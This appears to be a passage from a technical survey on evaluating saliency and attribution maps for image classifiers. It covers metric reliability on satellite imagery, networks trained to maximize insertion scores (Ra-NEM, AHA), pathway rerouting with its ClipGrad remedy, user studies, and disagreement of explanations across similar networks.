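A careful comparison of methods can still mislead if the metric is unreliable. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested ten metrics on five methods, including occlusion and LIME. They used ResNets trained on three collections of satellite images labeled with classes such as forest or farmland.

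They checked each metric with a procedure called MetaQuantus. It first adds slight noise to the images or to the network, which should leave the metric's scores and its ranking of the methods almost unchanged. It then adds enough noise to change the predicted class, which should make the scores clearly different and worse. The procedure combines four measurements of this behaviour into a reliability score between 0 and 1.

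The two most reliable metrics, which scored 0.79 and 0.68, measure how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. IROF scored 0.60, and a faithfulness metric similar to sensitivity-n scored 0.56. Only the two metrics that compare the map with the labelled area scored lower, at 0.52 and 0.51.

This does not mean researchers should replace faithfulness metrics with stability metrics, because a metric can respond consistently to noise without measuring faithfulness. On two of the three collections, a map of random numbers got a better average stability score than all five methods.

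Satellite images are difficult for removal tests because the same evidence repeats across the picture. In one example, covering part of a field with black raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. In another, hiding the half of the image that Grad-CAM ranked highest still left the probability at 0.64. The zebra with 20 interchangeable segments has the same problem.

IROF's reliability also depended on its settings. On the collection with ten colour and infrared bands, it scored 0.75 when it hid the least relevant segments first and filled them with the mean. Hiding the most relevant segments first lowered the score to 0.64 with the mean, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise. The order of removal therefore mattered more than the choice among these fills.

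One component of IROF's reliability is hard to explain. After disruptive noise, IROF should rank the original explanation above the disrupted one, but on this collection it did so only about 1 percent of the time. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the repeated evidence. Repeated evidence might make the two scores similar, but IROF would then still rank the original higher about half the time, so a rate near zero suggests a systematic reversal. IROF measures the fall in probability relative to its starting value, so it may score the disrupted explanation higher because the noise has made the prediction easier to change.

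Occlusion had the best average on the correlation metric (0.73) and LIME the worst (0.60). On IROF, both scored 0.58, slightly below the 0.61 scored by Grad-CAM and by DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. But LIME used only 15 superpixels here, while occlusion used overlapping windows, so the comparison again does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

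### Training a network to get a high score

If a good map is one with a high insertion score and a low deletion score, it seems natural to search for it directly. LiMA does something close to this for each picture. Two 2026 papers instead keep the classifier fixed and train a second network to produce maps that score well.

Møller and colleagues call their version Ra-NEM. Its masking network reads the classifier's internal representations of a picture and returns an attribution for every pixel. Each training step works as follows:

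1. Draw a random number k.
2. Add random noise to the attributions and keep the k highest pixels.
3. Fill the other pixels with black, a blur or noise.
4. Run the classifier, and adjust the masking network so that the original class becomes more probable.

Because k varies from step to step, the average result estimates the area under the insertion curve. Sorting has no useful gradient, so step 4 approximates the choice of the top k pixels with a smooth function.

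Other methods rank pixels by gradients or averages and are tested only afterwards on how well the ranking predicts the effect of removing pixels. If "importance" means that effect, optimizing for it directly should do at least as well. Møller and colleagues add that displaying a map as a single ranking already assumes that one order is right for every number of pixels k, so optimizing over all k requires no further assumption.

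The results partly support the claims made for Ra-NEM. Across four networks, its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. It also needed to remove less of the image to change the prediction, 21.2 percent on ConvNeXt compared with 43.8 percent for RISE. When the researchers randomized the classifier's weights, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones. Once trained, Ra-NEM produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, while RISE takes almost 13 seconds.

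However, these tests are not independent of the training. Ra-NEM kept its lead on ConvNeXt when Møller and colleagues tested it with noise, black and blur, but it was trained on the same three fills. The test of how much of the image must be masked before the prediction changes also uses a black fill. A good result with a fill that was absent from training, such as inpainting, would be stronger evidence that the maps generalize.

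*Learn to Rank* describes a similar method, AHA, for vision transformers. It replaces sorting with a matrix of soft assignments between regions and ranks, and trains on deletion and insertion together. A user can also refine the map for a particular picture with a few more gradient steps. The table compares AHA with TIS, which removes sets of tokens, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and the ViT-B/16 transformer. The last two columns come from a test that fades out each pixel according to its attribution. AHA does not optimize this test.

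| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Average fall in class score | Pictures whose score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| AHA | 0.473 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.527 | 12.5% | 42.3% |

Refined AHA does best on the measure it optimizes, but TIS is still ahead on the other two, which are the average fall in a picture's score (lower is better) and the number of pictures whose score rises (higher is better). On another transformer, ViT-B/32, refined AHA has the smallest average fall but again does not have the most pictures whose score rises. The optimization clearly helps, though less on measures it did not target.

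AHA's unrefined maps are also limited because the network that produces them processes the picture with a separate, general-purpose vision model. The classifier influences that network's training, but for a new picture it supplies only the class to explain. If the classifier recognizes a particular dog by its collar instead of its face, the map cannot reflect this unless the network learned to expect it from the training pictures. The refinement steps address this problem by running the classifier on masked copies of the picture. Ra-NEM depends on the classifier more directly, because it uses the classifier's representation of each picture, but it also predicts a ranking without testing it.

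### Pathway rerouting

A search for high insertion scores can also find pixels that have little to do with the original prediction. Suppose a classifier recognizes a dog by its head, but 200 scattered pixels from the same picture, shown against black, happen to form a texture that it also associates with dogs. In the complete picture, other pixels surround these 200 and the texture doesn't appear. A map that ranks the 200 pixels first gets an excellent insertion score because it correctly identifies pixels that produce a dog prediction against black, but it doesn't explain why the classifier predicted a dog from the complete picture.

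Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and test for it inside the network. They first built EQO, a method that optimizes the insertion score for each picture. It adjusts five soft masks, which hide between 10 and 90 percent of the picture, and keeps each visible area inside the next larger one. It then averages the masks to produce the attribution map.

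On ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, EQO had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method in the comparison. Its deletion score of 0.207 was the worst of all. Even so, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.642, compared with 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Both tests used the same fill, so this difference is the SRG, and ranking by SRG would have put EQO's maps first. The same happens on VGG16, so adding deletion to the test does not expose the problem.

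To find out whether the score depended on the original computation, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels in the network's last convolutional block, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. For every picture, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen below half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and computed

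ρ = insertion score with the channels off / original insertion score

A ρ near 1 means the map's score hardly depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. On the ResNet-50, ρ was 0.822 for EQO and between 0.382 and 0.458 for the other listed methods. Switching off the same number of random channels left ρ at about 0.995 for every method, so the lower values come from which channels were switched off rather than how many.

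This is good evidence that something differs about EQO, but part of the difference could be saturation. EQO pushes the score for its masked pictures as high as possible, so switching off the same channels may barely change the probability. Computing ρ from log-odds would help separate rerouting from extra confidence. The network may also have used several redundant groups of channels for the original picture, and the procedure switches off only enough of them to halve the probability.

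Another test avoids both objections. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimization on a black picture with a chosen class as the target. On every network they tested, the unconstrained method made the network predict the target class for at least 92.8 percent of targets. The picture contained no object, so the optimization must have created the evidence itself. The test doesn't show how much of any particular map arose this way.

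They also compared the network's activations for the masked pictures with those for the original. EQO's activations were further from the original's in absolute terms than any other method's. The direction of the activations is less informative, because Integrated Gradients matched the original's direction even less closely than EQO. Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of only 0.154, so its activations may differ mainly because the network rarely recognized its masked pictures.

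The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, changes the optimization but not the network. Its strictest version blocks any part of a gradient step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original picture. With this version, the insertion score on the ResNet-50 fell to 0.590 and ρ to 0.422. A looser version kept the insertion score at 0.626 and ρ at 0.458. Both scores are still higher than those of the existing methods in the comparison, which suggests that optimizing insertion can improve a map if the search cannot change the network's internal behaviour too much. With both versions, the black picture produced the requested class in less than 1 percent of cases.

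No single check was enough. Another version of ClipGrad had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, close to the existing methods, but still produced the requested class from a black picture 95.2 percent of the time. On a vision transformer, where the test masks tokens instead of channels, ρ was 0.453 for EQO and slightly higher for two established methods. The black-picture test also clearly separated the transformer versions with and without ClipGrad, which produced the requested class 0.1 and 99.5 percent of the time, respectively.

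Zhang and McMillan did not test Ra-NEM or AHA, which have less freedom to exploit a particular picture because a single trained network produces the maps for every picture. AHA also hides whole regions at least 8 pixels wide during training. *Learn to Rank* says this is partly because optimizing single pixels could exploit weaknesses specific to the classifier. Both features should reduce rerouting, but we can't tell from a higher insertion score whether they eliminate it. Once a method has been trained on a score, that score is weak evidence of its faithfulness, so the method should be tested with a measure it was not trained to optimize.

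### Do higher scores help people?

People who use an explanation usually want to predict when the classifier will fail, or to correct it. A map with a high faithfulness score may not help them do either. For example, the Shapley values for EITHER have the highest possible SRG, but a reader could wrongly take them to mean that hiding segment 1 halves the score.

Pihlgren and Främling say that research on the link between scores such as SRG and usefulness to people is limited, and that it is not known whether maps with a higher SRG are more useful. They cite Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) for the finding that attribution maps improve the joint performance of people and AI on some tasks. They also point out that people are likely to read a few large regions, a smooth heat map and a pattern of edges differently, and that most metrics would not capture these differences.

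The husky experiment measured whether students noticed that the classifier relied on snow, which is closer to what a user needs than a rating of how convincing a map looks. But it tested only one method on one deliberately flawed classifier, so it cannot show whether a method with a better faithfulness score would have helped the students more. The user studies of DSEG-LIME, ShapBPT and GLIME collected ratings or preferences, which mostly measure plausibility.

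A more direct experiment could use maps that differ in SRG for a known reason, such as LIME maps made with 50 and with 8,000 random masks. Each participant would see only one kind of map and predict how the classifier responds when a marked part of the picture is removed. If participants predicted no better with the higher-scoring maps, SRG would be a poor guide for choosing which explanation to show people.

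### Do models that behave alike get the same explanation?

People may also want to use an explanation to learn about a task, not only about one classifier. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested whether a map for one network shows what matters for the task in general when several networks do the task equally well. It used networks that predict how authentic people judge AI-generated images to be.

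The study used 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people. It kept six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small prediction module on top of each one ten times, with different random starting points and data splits. It then compared maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that blackens squares of three sizes around every pixel.

For the same network, retraining the module changed the maps fairly little. The average correlation between LIME maps ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the network. Across different networks, the LIME maps had relatively low correlations, and the maps from blackened squares had correlations near zero on average. The exception was the closely related networks VGG16 and VGG19, whose blackened-square maps had a correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately.

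These networks had roughly similar accuracy, with correlations of between 0.50 and 0.63 between their predictions and the human ratings, but they could still give different answers for individual images. The study also found that the VGG networks mostly tracked image quality. After the part of the ratings explained by quality was removed, their predictions had almost no relation to authenticity, while those of the other four networks kept a weak one. It would be surprising if all six had the same faithful map.

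Two networks that give the same output for every ordinary image could still have different maps, because they might respond differently when parts of the image are missing. If their outputs also matched for every masked copy, LIME would return the same map for both, given the same segments and masks. Low agreement between networks is therefore not evidence that the maps are unfaithful. The disagreement may come partly from real differences in what the networks use and partly from how each one responds to the fill.

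The agreement within each network is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because only the small module changed. Retraining the whole network could produce larger differences.

The study then averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions, which raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. LIME's linear model reproduced this ensemble's output fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. Yet LIME's maps had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 with those made by blackening squares, although both methods explained the same ensemble. The methods used different masks and fills, so each map could correctly show the effect of a different way of removing part of the image.
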